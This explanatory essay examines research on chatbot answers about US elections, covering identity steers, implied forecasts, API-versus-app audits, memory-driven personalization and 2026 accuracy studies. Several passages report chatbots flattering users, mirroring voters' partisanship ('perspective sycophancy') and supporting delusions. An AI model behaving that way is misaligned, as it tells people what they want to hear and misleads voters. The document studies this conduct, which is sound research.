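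Race and gender pose another problem, because the model has to infer what a description implies. A user who writes "I am Hispanic" might get a useful note about voting materials in Spanish, but might also get a list of issues that puts immigration first when they care mostly about taxes. Party affiliation is at least some evidence of a person's views, though plenty of Republicans and Democrats disagree with their party on healthcare.

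Kulp reports Cen's suggestion that a chatbot could begin with a fairly generic answer and let the user shape it through conversation by choosing what to hear more about. She thinks there is value in "slowing things down". The model would then have less need to guess from a label. This approach depends on people asking a second question. A voter using a chatbot while filling out a ballot may stop at the first answer, which is a good reason for that answer to cover both sides.

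## Can chatbots' answers reveal election predictions, and do these match the polls?

On September 23, 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that 42 percent of voters in exit polls would rate Harris favorably, 51 percent would rate her unfavorably, and 7 percent would skip the question. The next day it declined to predict how each income group would vote. But people mostly vote for candidates they like, so predicting favorability already partly predicts the vote.

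Many of the 2024 models would not name a winner, presumably because of their safety training, but they answered other questions with numbers that implied one. Cen and colleagues used those numbers to work out each model's implied election result.

The same puzzle affects how to interpret the Observatory, whose fixed list includes predictions of results, as Abazorius reported. Chatbots will forecast a winner if pushed, although Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, a software vendor's blog post, lists this among the things they would not do in 2026. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, published in a political newsletter, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots to read the polls and betting markets and then give one answer each. All ten forecast that Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. Without the polls, six of the ten predicted that Republicans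 would keep the Senate.

That test was informal, but it suggests that a forecast from a chatbot with web search may mostly summarize other people's forecasts. This is another reason to check whether a chatbot on the dashboard could search the web.

### Which candidate is the most honest?

Cen's team also used the 27 questions about traits to look for hidden views of the candidates. To see which candidate a model linked with a trait, they dropped the scores for "Other" and "Unsure" and rescaled the rest to total 100. An answer that scored 0.3 for Harris, 0.1 for Trump and 0.1 for Biden would become 60, 20 and 20.

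On average across eleven models, Harris scored high on "compassionate" and "honorable", and Trump on "divisive", "temperamental" and "charismatic". Biden scored higher than both on "collaborative", "diplomatic" and "pragmatic", although he had left the race. Harris and Trump scored about the same on "competent", "ethical", "likable" and "trustworthy".

All three candidates got similar, middling scores for "weak", despite the public argument about Biden's age. The researchers suspect that companies trained their models not to call anyone weak. But the rescaling could produce the same result. It would turn a refusal that scored 0.1 for each candidate and 0.9 for "Unsure" into an even three-way split, and "weak" was one of the traits that models most often refused to assign.

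After Harris's nomination on August 5, Biden's share fell for every trait except "incompetent". Because the shares have to add up to 100, his rivals gained. Harris picked up most of what he lost on "charismatic", "compassionate" and "strategic", while Trump picked up most of it on "competent", "decisive" and "trustworthy".

Eight of the eleven models had no web access and could not have learned of the nomination, so either the other three produced most of this shift or something other than the news did. The comparison also compares two weeks of answers with fourteen, and the later period includes the unexplained September changes and the week after the vote.

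### How to get from an exit poll to a winner

An exit poll shows how voters as a whole, and each candidate's supporters, answered a question. If everyone voted for either Harris or Trump, the overall figure is the average of the two groups' figures, weighted by group size. Someone who knows all three figures can therefore calculate each candidate's share of the vote.

Let *A* be the share of all voters who give a certain answer, *H* the share of Harris voters who give it, and *T* the share of Trump voters who give it. If *h* is Harris's share of the vote, then

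*A* = *h* × *H* + (1 − *h*) × *T*

and therefore

*h* = (*A* − *T*) / (*H* − *T*)

Here is how that works with three sets of invented answers from one model:

| Answer | All voters | Harris voters | Trump voters | Implied Harris share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life will be better for the next generation | 38% | 50% | 30% | 8 / 20 = 40% |
| Climate change was an important factor | 56% | 80% | 20% | 36 / 60 = 60% |
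| The economy is good | 25% | 50% | 30% | −5 / 20 = −25% |

The answers about the next generation imply an easy win for Trump, while those about climate change imply an equally easy win for Harris. The answers about the economy don't fit any possible electorate, because the overall figure is lower than the figure for either group.

Small errors matter most when the two groups give similar answers. In the climate example, where the groups are 60 points apart, raising the overall figure by one point adds less than two points to Harris's implied share. If the groups were only four points apart, as they might be when asked whether this was their first election, the same one-point increase would add 25 points.

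Cen and colleagues wrote 41 questions modeled on past exit polls. They asked the models to predict the answers of voters in general and of people who voted for Harris, Trump and Biden. That gives three unknown weights:

*x*(all) = *b*₁ × *x*(Harris) + *b*₂ × *x*(Trump) + *b*₃ × *x*(Biden)

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Each *x* is a list of the percentages a model predicted for every possible answer on every day from July 23 to election day. A question with five possible answers gives up to 530 equations (5 answers times 106 days), and software searches for weights that solve them. The researchers left out any question for which the software found no solution, so their charts omit some of the worst contradictions.

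If a model predicts similar answers from Biden's and Harris's supporters, the equations give little basis for dividing the weight between the two candidates, so the team also ran a version with only Harris and Trump. Each version uses a single set of weights for the whole period, so neither can show whether a model's implied forecast changed during the campaign.

### What GPT-4o's answers implied

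The researchers discuss only GPT-4o's implied forecasts in detail and note that other models behaved differently. In the version without Biden, GPT-4o's answers on policy issues tended to imply an electorate closer to Harris's voters, while its answers about the candidates, the next generation and how well the federal government was working implied one closer to Trump's.

According to MIT CSAIL, questions about education, immigration and racial equality favored Harris, but questions about taxes favored Trump.

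GPT-4o predicted that voters overall would mostly call crime an important or a minor factor, while Trump's voters would call it important or the most important. That made the electorate look more like Harris's supporters. GPT-4o also predicted that the share of people expecting life to be better for the next generation would be lower among all voters than among Harris's, Trump's or Biden's voters, which is impossible for the same reason as the numbers in the invented economy example.

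One possible reason is that the team sent every question separately. When GPT-4o estimated the answers of all voters, it couldn't see its earlier prediction for Trump's voters, so the two could be inconsistent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) reports a similar problem in AI systems made of several components. Asked separately about three possible outcomes for the 2026 Senate majority, the components gave probabilities of 0.58, 0.27 and 0.26, which add up to about 1.1 instead of 1.

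The contradiction over who would win may be less serious than it sounds. Trump won the 2024 popular vote by about a point and a half, so if one question implied 52 percent for Harris and another implied 48 percent, both would have been close to the result despite naming different winners. The distance between the implied shares is what matters, and a count of "Harris wins" and "Trump wins" doesn't show it. The weights also give no information about the Electoral College, which decides the presidency.

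### How the predictions compared with real polls

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses the same dataset. It compares the models' daily predictions of how voters would rate Harris and Trump, made without any description of the user, with five polls drawn at random from an archive.

The researchers measure error as the percentage of people a model predicted would view a candidate favorably minus the percentage who did in the poll. They do not combine the errors into a single score for each model.

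All nine model configurations in the comparison predicted higher favorability for Harris than the polls found, by 10 to 40 points. The median prediction was about 60 percent, 10 to 15 points above the polls' average. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o predicted well above 80 percent, while polls showed voters almost evenly divided. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, and Gemini 1.0 Pro with web search came closest to the polls. Web access did not consistently help the other models.

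For Trump, the errors were mostly 5 to 10 points and their direction depended on the poll:

| Poll | Dates in 2024 | People questioned | Predicted Trump favorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | July 26–28 | 1,025 adults | Above the poll |
| ABC News/Ipsos | August 23–27 | 2,496 adults | Above, by about 10–15 points |
| Quinnipiac | August 23–27 | 1,611 likely voters | Below, typically by 5–8 points |
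| Gallup | September 16–28 | 1,023 adults | Below, typically by 5–8 points |
| CNN | October 20–23 | 1,704 registered voters | Above the poll |

ABC and Quinnipiac polled on the same five days, yet the models' estimates were too high compared with one poll and too low compared with the other. The two polls must have differed by more than ten points, perhaps because Quinnipiac questioned only likely voters. Much of the models' apparent error on Trump therefore comes from disagreement among pollsters.

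The same doubt applies to Harris, but it can't explain a 30-point gap. A fairer objection is that the models had to predict an exit poll of people who voted in November, while the benchmarks come from surveys of the general public or registered voters taken as early as July. The actual exit polls would have been a better test.

GPT-4o's figure for Harris is also hard to reconcile with the earlier study, where its answers about voters' views of Harris implied an electorate closer to Trump's. Suppose GPT-4o predicted that 80 percent of all voters viewed her favorably. Even if every Harris voter did, more than 60 percent of Trump voters would also have to view her favorably for the implied Harris share to fall below half. The earlier result may come from a different question, such as how well she was handling her job. Otherwise, one of the two analyses probably contains a mistake, which someone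 could check in the public dataset.

Parikh and her coauthors give Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prediction of 42 percent for Harris as their sample answer. That prediction also goes against the pattern they report, but it is only one day's answer, and their finding is about averages.

The comparison also leaves out models that refused to answer. GPT-4 and the version of Gemini 1.0 Pro without search gave no usable figures for either candidate. Claude 3 Haiku refused for Harris but answered for Trump. If the models most likely to give a number are also the most overconfident, the comparison will overstate how wrong models are in general.

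### Did the predictions follow public opinion?

A model could be wrong about the level of support and still be useful if its predictions rose and fell with the polls. Parikh and colleagues checked for this using seven-day rolling averages. The excess for Harris persisted throughout the period, and many models' predictions stayed the same for days before changing.

GPT-4o gave the same prediction for Trump throughout. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search changed its prediction almost daily, probably far more often than public opinion changed. Five polls by different organizations are too few to establish a trend, so the study is better evidence of the models' average errors than of how well they tracked changes in opinion.

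The errors resemble a lean to the left, but Parikh and her coauthors distinguish overestimating how many people like Harris from preferring her. They suggest that models had a decade of varied text about Trump to learn from, and much less about Harris as a presidential candidate. That could explain why the models disagreed more about her, but not why all of them erred in her favor. Safety training may have contributed, if it taught models to give the answer that seemed more socially acceptable.

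Different methods may predict elections better. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes simulating individual voters in the 2021 Czech parliamentary election from their social and demographic profiles. The GPT-4o models' mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between predicted and actual party shares, was within the range of late polls. But those models came out years after the election and their training data may have included the result, making this an easier test than forecasting an election that hasn't happened.

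Parikh and her coauthors asked their question plainly, and say their results do not show how well a model optimized for forecasting could do. They recommend correcting a model's output against past polls and combining it with new polls.

### Is "belief" the right word?

Podimata told Kulp that researchers need to know "what the models actually 'believe'". The quotation marks around "believe" are apt, because GPT-4o doesn't seem to have a single unstated forecast of who will win. If it did, different exit-poll questions should have led back to roughly the same vote shares, but the shares varied with the topic of the question.

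People's survey answers are also inconsistent and change with the wording of a question. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that the models' contradictions may reflect something about voters' opinions as the models learned them, and are not necessarily a flaw. Still, "implicit prediction" is a safer term than "belief", because it describes what a set of answers implies without assuming that the model contains a forecast. Calling it a belief would be better justified if answers to several unrelated questions implied the same result and that result changed sensibly when the model read a new poll.

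### Could a hidden forecast influence voters?

In their Time essay, Podimata and Cen argue that the models' "beliefs" and subtle framing could shape what voters think is true or normal, even when a chatbot refuses to pick a winner. They offer no test of this on voters. The implicit predictions themselves seem unlikely to influence voters, since a voter would have to ask the same exit-poll question about several groups and solve for the weights to find them.

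Chatbots could more plausibly influence voters through direct answers about public opinion. Someone who asks what Americans think of a candidate and reads that 80 percent like her may conclude that disliking her is unusual, even though about half the country dislikes her. Experiments with voters would be needed to test whether this changes votes.

The Observatory compares how chatbots' answers change with how the user is described. These comparisons should be easier to interpret for forecasts than for issues such as gun control, because the likely winner of the Senate does not depend on who is asking. If a chatbot regularly gave each party's supporters better odds for their own side, it would be telling them what they wanted to hear.

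## Do the recorded answers match what real users see?

On November 9, 2026, six days after the vote, Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project criticized chatbot audits, mainly because they typically leave out users' chat histories. It used the Observatory as its example. An imagined Republican on the Observatory's dashboard has a party and perhaps a home state, but none of the earlier conversations a real Republican may have had with ChatGPT over the past year, such as questions about mortgage rates, a sick parent and the price of diesel.

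The Princeton researchers also object that an API lacks the app's standing instructions and some of its tools. They don't state outright in their post that the Observatory uses an API. The point about personalization applies even to an audit that uses the apps, unless its accounts have histories like those of real users.

### How different are the API and the app?

A researcher can add some of the missing parts to an API request, such as a system prompt or a search tool. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a paper on testing chatbots' health advice, notes that this never fully reproduces the app, partly because companies don't document all of its settings. According to the Princeton team, ChatGPT also often has access to a user's full name, approximate location and usage data, even with memory off. A first name and a town in rural Iowa, for example, are weak evidence of how somebody votes.

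In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared models' performance through the API and in the app, with personalization switched off. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical test questions to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both routes within seconds of each other, and ran every question five times. The nine tests covered subjects such as math, general knowledge and social bias. On average, the models scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. They were also slightly more consistent through the API, where two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9 percent of the time, compared with 94.8 percent in the apps.

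Some gaps were much larger than the three points on the math test. One test gave the model an account of a personal dispute, then a version with right and wrong reversed. A model that sides with the writer both times is telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on this test in the app than through the API, so an API audit would have greatly understated how sycophantic the chatbot was for app users.

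The models' ranking also changed between the API and the app. On the social bias test, GPT-5.4 scored better than GPT-5.3 through the API but worse in the app. Across the nine tests, the average correlation between the API and app rankings was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. A chatbot that is more even-handed than another company's through the API could therefore be less even-handed in the app.

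To test whether system prompts explained the gap, Jennifer Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions to their API requests. This made the API about as inconsistent as the apps, but the average accuracy gap, ignoring direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the app and the API ran the same version of each model, so version differences may account for part of the gap.

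Longer conversations can produce larger differences between the API and the app. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each about conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudoscience, with another AI model playing the user. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, including flattery and support for delusions, through the API as in the app. In the app, it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less and behaved somewhat worse in the app.

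That reversal makes it hard to correct API results with a simple adjustment. The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and access method, and none were about choosing a candidate, so its exact ratios may not hold for elections.

Neither of these studies used real people's accounts. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, then compared the replies with repeated API calls to the same models. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, the API answers included Tesla 93 percent of the time and Patagonia 91 percent, compared with 35 and 37 percent in the users' accounts.

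This is a big difference, but it doesn't show what memory does. The users' chatbots also differed from the API in their instructions, tools and histories, and any of these could have broadened the recommendations. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers would need to switch it on and off within the same account.

### An audit in voters' own accounts

The Algorithms+Elections Project studied 160 ChatGPT users between October 31 and November 3. The participants said they were US citizens and lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa or Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. They told the team their party, ideology, feelings toward each party and voting plans. The team never passed this information to ChatGPT, though ChatGPT may have inferred some of it from earlier conversations.

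Each participant installed a browser extension that sent the questions through their own account and recorded the replies. It asked every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Political scientists on the project had chosen questions of four kinds:

- candidates' positions, such as where Ohio's Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption
- the current administration, such as how tariffs had affected the country
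- voting advice, such as whom to support in Texas for someone who cared most about the cost of living
- local election news, such as what happened at a Trump rally in Port Huron

Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, then rated the partisan slant of each answer from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side). The models received all four answers to a question together, in random order and without labels showing which ones used memory.

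The participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part. This was a sensible protection, but the details they most wanted to hide may also have been the best evidence of ChatGPT using its memory of them, so the audit could understate the effect of memory. The user's name and location may also have been visible with memory on or off, so the answers without memory may not show what ChatGPT tells someone it knows nothing about.

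### How to separate memory from chance

The team asked each question twice per setting because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the ratings of the two answers with memory, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ the ratings of the two without. There are four ways to pair an answer with memory and an answer without. The estimate for one question is the average gap across those four pairs, minus the gap between repeats:

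effect = average of |*P* − *T*| − |*T*₁ − *T*₂|

If memory made no difference, all four answers would come from the same pool. The gap between settings would then be the same, on average, as the gap between repeats, and the effect would average zero. (The post's diagram describes the subtracted part as the gap between answers in the same setting, which might also include the two answers with memory. In the example below, both versions give the same results.)

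Here are invented ratings for three users:

| User | With memory | Without memory | Gap between settings | Gap between repeats | Effect | Shift toward own party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, a Democrat | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Ben, a Republican | +1, +1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Carla, a Democrat | 0, +1 | −1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose Ana had asked only once in each setting. Her first answers, −1 with memory and 0 without, would suggest that ChatGPT leaned toward the Democrats because of what it had stored about her. Her second answers, 0 with memory and −1 without, would suggest the opposite. Both settings average −0.5 over the two rounds, so the four ratings together show no shift. A journalist who publishes two screenshots of different answers likewise can't tell whether the difference would appear again if the question were repeated.

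Ben's ratings look much more convincing, but four answers are still too few to show personalization. If every answer had an equal chance of a 0 or a +1, whatever the memory setting, one user in 16 would get this exact pattern. Among 160 users, about ten would have apparently clear evidence of personalization.

The average effect for the three users is about 0.17 points, but the average shift toward their own party is zero because Carla's answers moved toward the other side. Memory can therefore change answers without moving them toward the user's politics, and the Princeton team needed a separate measure of direction to distinguish the two effects.

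The Princeton estimate is an average over many people and questions, so much of the chance variation in individual answers cancels out. That makes the audit's two repeats per setting less of a problem than Metaxa and Engler's advice to send each prompt 15 to 25 times might suggest. Two repeats would be a weakness if the aim were to describe how memory affected Ana in particular.

### How large was the effect of memory?

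For the real participants, the gap between settings was larger than the gap between repeats by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. (A standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings around their average, which works out to about 0.8 points here.) If memory had no effect, a result this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand audits.

With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party. The evidence for this is weaker, because chance alone could produce such a shift in up to one audit in 20.

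Both effects are small. The scale runs six points from end to end, and an average change of 0.1 points is equivalent to one answer in ten moving by one point and the rest not changing. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer with memory would be closer to the user's side than one without memory about 53 times in 100, instead of 50. Answers to Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions, so if the shifts were equal, memory moved them apart by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is less than a fifth of a point.

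A small average change can include a few large ones, and the team's two published examples are large. In one, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. Both came with memory on, but that would happen one time in four even if memory made no difference.

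In the other example, an Ohio Republican whose main concern was prescription drug costs asked whom to support in the Senate race. ChatGPT's answer was rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, a shift toward the user's party but only to the middle of the scale.

The Ohio case also shows a problem with how the team words its main finding, that personalized responses "contain more partisan slant". The estimator measures how far answers with memory are from answers without it, not how far either set is from zero. The Ohio answer would count as a difference of 1.5 points even though the personalized version was more balanced. To support its wording, the team would need to compare the average distance from zero in each setting.

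The Princeton team found that memory changed the slant of answers most on news-related questions, and attributed the differences mainly to what the answers emphasized. The tone and sources were not substantially different, although answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's post, as quoted by Nieman Lab. The healthcare answers from 2024 differed in a similar way, giving much the same facts in a different order and wording.

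Before this audit, there was little direct evidence on news. As late as April 2026, the Columbia Journalism Review overview *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reported that nobody had directly tested how personalization affects the presentation of news and its sources. The Princeton team calls its results preliminary. When the Algorithms+Elections Project reposted them on November 18, it kept the same headline numbers and the warning that they might change.

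### Telling a chatbot your party, or letting it guess

The Observatory's steers state a user's identity just before the question. Memory is less direct, because the chatbot has to store something about the user and later treat it as relevant. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 stored memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that ChatGPT had created 96 percent of them without being asked. About half contained psychological insights about the user. Most (84 percent) were based directly on what the user had told ChatGPT, and the basis for the rest was less certain.

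Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT would act on politics it had to infer. They created one persona with typical Republican opinions, one with typical Democratic opinions and a neutral one with none. The two political personas held opposite views on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs, but never named a party. The researchers gave ChatGPT these views either through *custom instructions*, a settings box whose contents apply to every conversation, or by chatting until ChatGPT stored the views in memory.

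The second way proved difficult. ChatGPT stored nothing when the researchers repeated one persona's opinions up to ten times. When they discussed the reasons for legal abortion instead, it saved that view on the eighth message, then saved the same persona's support for diversity programs and gun control at once. It saved nothing for the Republican persona after 11 messages in favor of gun rights. If real accounts work like this, ChatGPT could store very different memories of two equally committed voters, and a single label such as "I am a Republican" couldn't represent both.

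After giving ChatGPT the personas' views, the researchers asked it eight questions on other subjects. Answers to the Republican persona used "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic persona favored "democracy" and "global". Custom instructions and memory had similar effects. This gives some support for using steers, because a custom instruction is much like a steer that the user writes once.

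With three personas and eight questions, though, it's hard to know how much of the difference was chance. The memories were also unusually political. A note about abortion may affect answers more in an account made for an experiment than in one full of recipes and spreadsheets, so the experiment may show a stronger effect than most people's memories have. Angelina Wang and colleagues found a hint of this in their study of 800 users. When they gave the API a written profile of an imagined user, its recommendations tended to vary more than those in real accounts. Adding old conversations from a public collection, however, produced less variety than the real accounts did.

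A steer such as "I am a Democrat" could also understate the effect of memory for some people. It gives the model only the user's party, whereas an account with extensive memory may also record that the user volunteers for a campaign, distrusts a particular candidate or has already asked about that candidate's race six times.

Two studies give conflicting evidence about GPT-4o's political lean. The persona study compared answers by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. The closest match was between the neutral persona's answers and those for the Democratic persona with custom instructions. But Cen and colleagues, using embeddings and stated identities, found that the model's unsteered answers were slightly closer to the Republican ones. At least one of these measures is therefore a poor guide to the model's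 political lean, and possibly both are.

Researchers at MIT and Penn State studied 38 people's conversations with several models, with and without memory, and reported what they call "perspective sycophancy". According to CJR, the chatbots reflected users' political beliefs back to them, and even aligned a news update with a user's perspective. The Princeton results point in the same direction.

### Can AI models judge political slant?

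The Princeton audit depends on two AI judges, and so may any attempt to summarize the Observatory's much larger collection of answers. If the judges' own politics led both to rate every answer half a point too far toward the Republicans, the gaps between answers would stay the same, because the half point would cancel when one rating was subtracted from another. A constant bias would matter a great deal for a claim that ChatGPT leans left or right overall, but much less for an estimate of how memory changes the answers.

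A bias that depends on the memory setting would not cancel out. An answer that begins by mentioning the user's work at a gun shop shows the judges that ChatGPT used memory, whatever order they read the answers in. A judge might then rate the same arguments as more Republican because of who seemed to be asking. The team removes sensitive details, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. To test for this bias, the team could add such an opening to an answer written without memory and see whether its rating changed.

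What counts as slant is also unclear when a voter states a priority. If a voter asks which candidate would do more about drug prices, and one candidate has made them a central issue, an accurate answer may favor that candidate. Even if two judges agreed on a rating of −1.5, their agreement would not show that the answer was unfair.

Human raters can also be inconsistent. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, two research assistants graded the same replies for behaviors such as flattery and pushback, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.41. Each agreed more with the AI judge than with the other assistant. Using the AI judge instead of the humans did not change any of the main results. This suggests that an AI judge can be about as useful as a lightly trained person, at least for behaviors with a written definition.

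AI judges do worse at predicting what real users will think. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four AI judges could identify the parts of personalized research reports that readers disliked. For every part a reader disliked, the test included two that the same reader liked, so always guessing "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four judges did significantly better.

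The result is a reason not to treat an AI judge's 0 as proof that voters would find an answer fair, although rating slant is a different task and in some ways an easier one, because it doesn't depend on a stranger's tastes. Having Republicans and Democrats rate a sample of the answers would show whether people can notice a difference of a tenth of a point on the AI judges' scale.

### Why keep a fixed list of questions?

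The Princeton audit was also narrow, covering four days, five states and one company's chatbot. Its participants volunteered to install software that recorded their conversations, and they may differ from other users in how much they have told ChatGPT. The team chose the questions and their wording, so even this audit didn't capture what people ask on their own. Angelina Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their field study.

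A four-day sample can't show whether answers changed during the campaign, and changes can be large. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API tests with another project's August results from the same 14 conversation openings. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. By October the balance had reversed, although the model's name in the API was the same. GPT-4o's results barely changed, so different testing methods probably don't explain the change in GPT-5.

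Apps can change while the API stays the same. CyberScoop reported that in February, between two rounds of a study of election answers, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for election questions in private browsing mode and showed only links. The researchers noticed because they tested the product itself more than once. An audit of Google's models through the API could have missed the change.

Asking chatbots identical questions also makes it possible to compare companies, and the Observatory isn't the only project that does this. For its website *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, Voting Monitor asks ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same voter questions every day, and it had collected almost 275,000 answers by the start of November. Over 30 days, at least one of the four chatbots named a different candidate from the others on 42 percent of the questions.

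Random variation could also produce that figure, so it isn't strong evidence that the choice of chatbot matters. Four identical chatbots that each name one candidate 87 percent of the time and a rival 13 percent would all agree on only about 57 percent of questions. At least one would differ on the other 43 percent. To show that the companies' chatbots differ, an analyst would need to compare how often their answers conflict with how often each chatbot's own answers vary when a question is repeated, much as the Princeton team compared memory settings.

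The Observatory's team would need nearly 770 answers with a steer and as many without to detect an effect as small as the Princeton one, with a margin of error of 0.1 standard deviations. Collecting that many answers in the apps would be slow. Jennifer Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, to respect the companies' limits and avoid being mistaken for an abusive bot. At that rate, a single account would need more than ten days to send the 12,638 prompts that the 2024 MIT study sent each model in a full pass. The companies' terms of service may also forbid automated use of the apps.

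For these reasons, the Princeton objection seems to me too broad if it means that we can learn little from fixed prompts, but valid against any claim that the dashboard shows what a particular voter saw.

 This matters most for comparisons between parties, where the dashboard depends on a steer standing in for a person's history.

Researchers could combine the two methods at modest cost. During the same week, they could ask 20 of the Observatory's questions in the accounts of a few hundred Republicans and Democrats, and also send them with the matching steers. If the steers moved answers three times as far as memory did, readers could treat the dashboard's party gaps as overestimates of what typical users see. If the steers moved answers less than memory did, the dashboard would be missing some of the tailoring it was built to find.

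## How accurate were chatbots on the 2026 midterms, and what sources did they cite?

In 2026, Arizona voters had five calendar days after the election, until Sunday, November 8, to confirm that a mail ballot was theirs if officials could not match its signature to the one on file. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that five of the six AI models asked about this deadline in June gave an older limit of five business days. A voter who trusted that answer could have contacted the county on Tuesday, November 10, two days too late.

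Those five answers would have looked reassuring on a dashboard, because models from five different companies agreed. The Observatory records answers, which shows whether they vary, but finding out whether they are right requires checking them against the law, a court ruling or an official list of candidates. Several other groups did that in 2026. Their headline failure rates range from 0 to 90 percent, mostly because they asked different questions and counted different things as failures.

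### Voting rules in ten states

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, published the Arizona result on September 3 as part of a larger study. Its researchers wrote 20 questions for each of ten states. Five were leading questions about election controversies. The other 15 were questions a voter might ask, such as how to register or what ID to bring, and about half of those 15 concerned the state's own rules. The researchers asked six models every question in English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. They used each company's free version, with web search on.

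Before grading the chatbots' answers to the ordinary questions, the researchers wrote their own full answer to each question, using official websites and reporting on lawsuits and new laws. An AI model then flagged possible mistakes, and seven analysts classified each chatbot answer as accurate and complete, incomplete, outdated, or wrong for some other reason. In English, 71 percent of the answers were accurate and complete, 16 percent were incomplete, and 12 percent were outdated or wrong.

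| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | More than 20 points |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 63% | More than 20 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | More than 20 points |

Each English figure comes from 150 answers, so chance could easily explain the five-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini and the order of the other four. The gap of about 20 points between the top two and the rest is unlikely to be chance.

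De la Fuente and colleagues treat the 12 percent as the answers that could seriously mislead a voter. Their grading guide is stricter, defining an incomplete answer as one whose core is correct but which could still lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a wasted trip. By that definition, up to 29 percent of the English answers could have led someone to lose their vote. The analysts also counted some milder omissions as incomplete, so the real share is probably between the two figures.

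Chatbots did worst on rules that had changed recently or that depended on the voter's circumstances. In at least one of the two languages, every model's answers about Pennsylvania stated that officials could reject a mail ballot just because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong. A court had ruled in 2025 that they could not. Answers about Minnesota often stated that the witness to an absentee ballot had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although any adult US citizen has been able to serve as a witness since 2024.

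The scores for individual states suggest two causes of error. In Arizona the models scored fairly close together and none got above 70 percent, which suggests that the current rules were hard for any of them to find. In Ohio the best model scored 83 percent and the worst 30, so the information was probably available and some models handled it badly. (Each of those scores rests on only 30 answers.)

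The models also did better when the voter already knew what to ask. Utah requires mail voters to write a four-digit identification number on the ballot envelope, but a ballot without it can still count if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, as a voter unaware of the rule might, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the four digits, and 4 of those 9 explained what happens without them.

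ISD asked each question once per model and language, far fewer times than Metaxa and Engler recommend. It also picked states with new laws, lawsuits and a history of election disputes, so 29 percent is not a national estimate.

### Everyday searches about close races

Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, commissioned a much larger test from the consultancy Dewey Digital. It covered seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Mode and AI Overviews. The questions were about 63 House, Senate and governor's races that forecasters rated as close, and covered who was winning, the candidates' positions and scandals, and how to vote. They came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which makes them closer to what people type than questions written by researchers.

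By late October the project had collected 151,872 answers containing 1,571,181 citations, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The result that most news reports quoted comes from a sample of October answers to questions about how to vote. Of these, 13.9 percent contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Across all types of question, 5.1 percent of answers had a clear factual error, or 10.9 percent if misleading claims are included.

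Accuracy varied more between products than between questions. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If the sample was split evenly among the seven products, the other four had an average error rate of about 7 percent. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, which is more harmful than giving deadlines that are too early.

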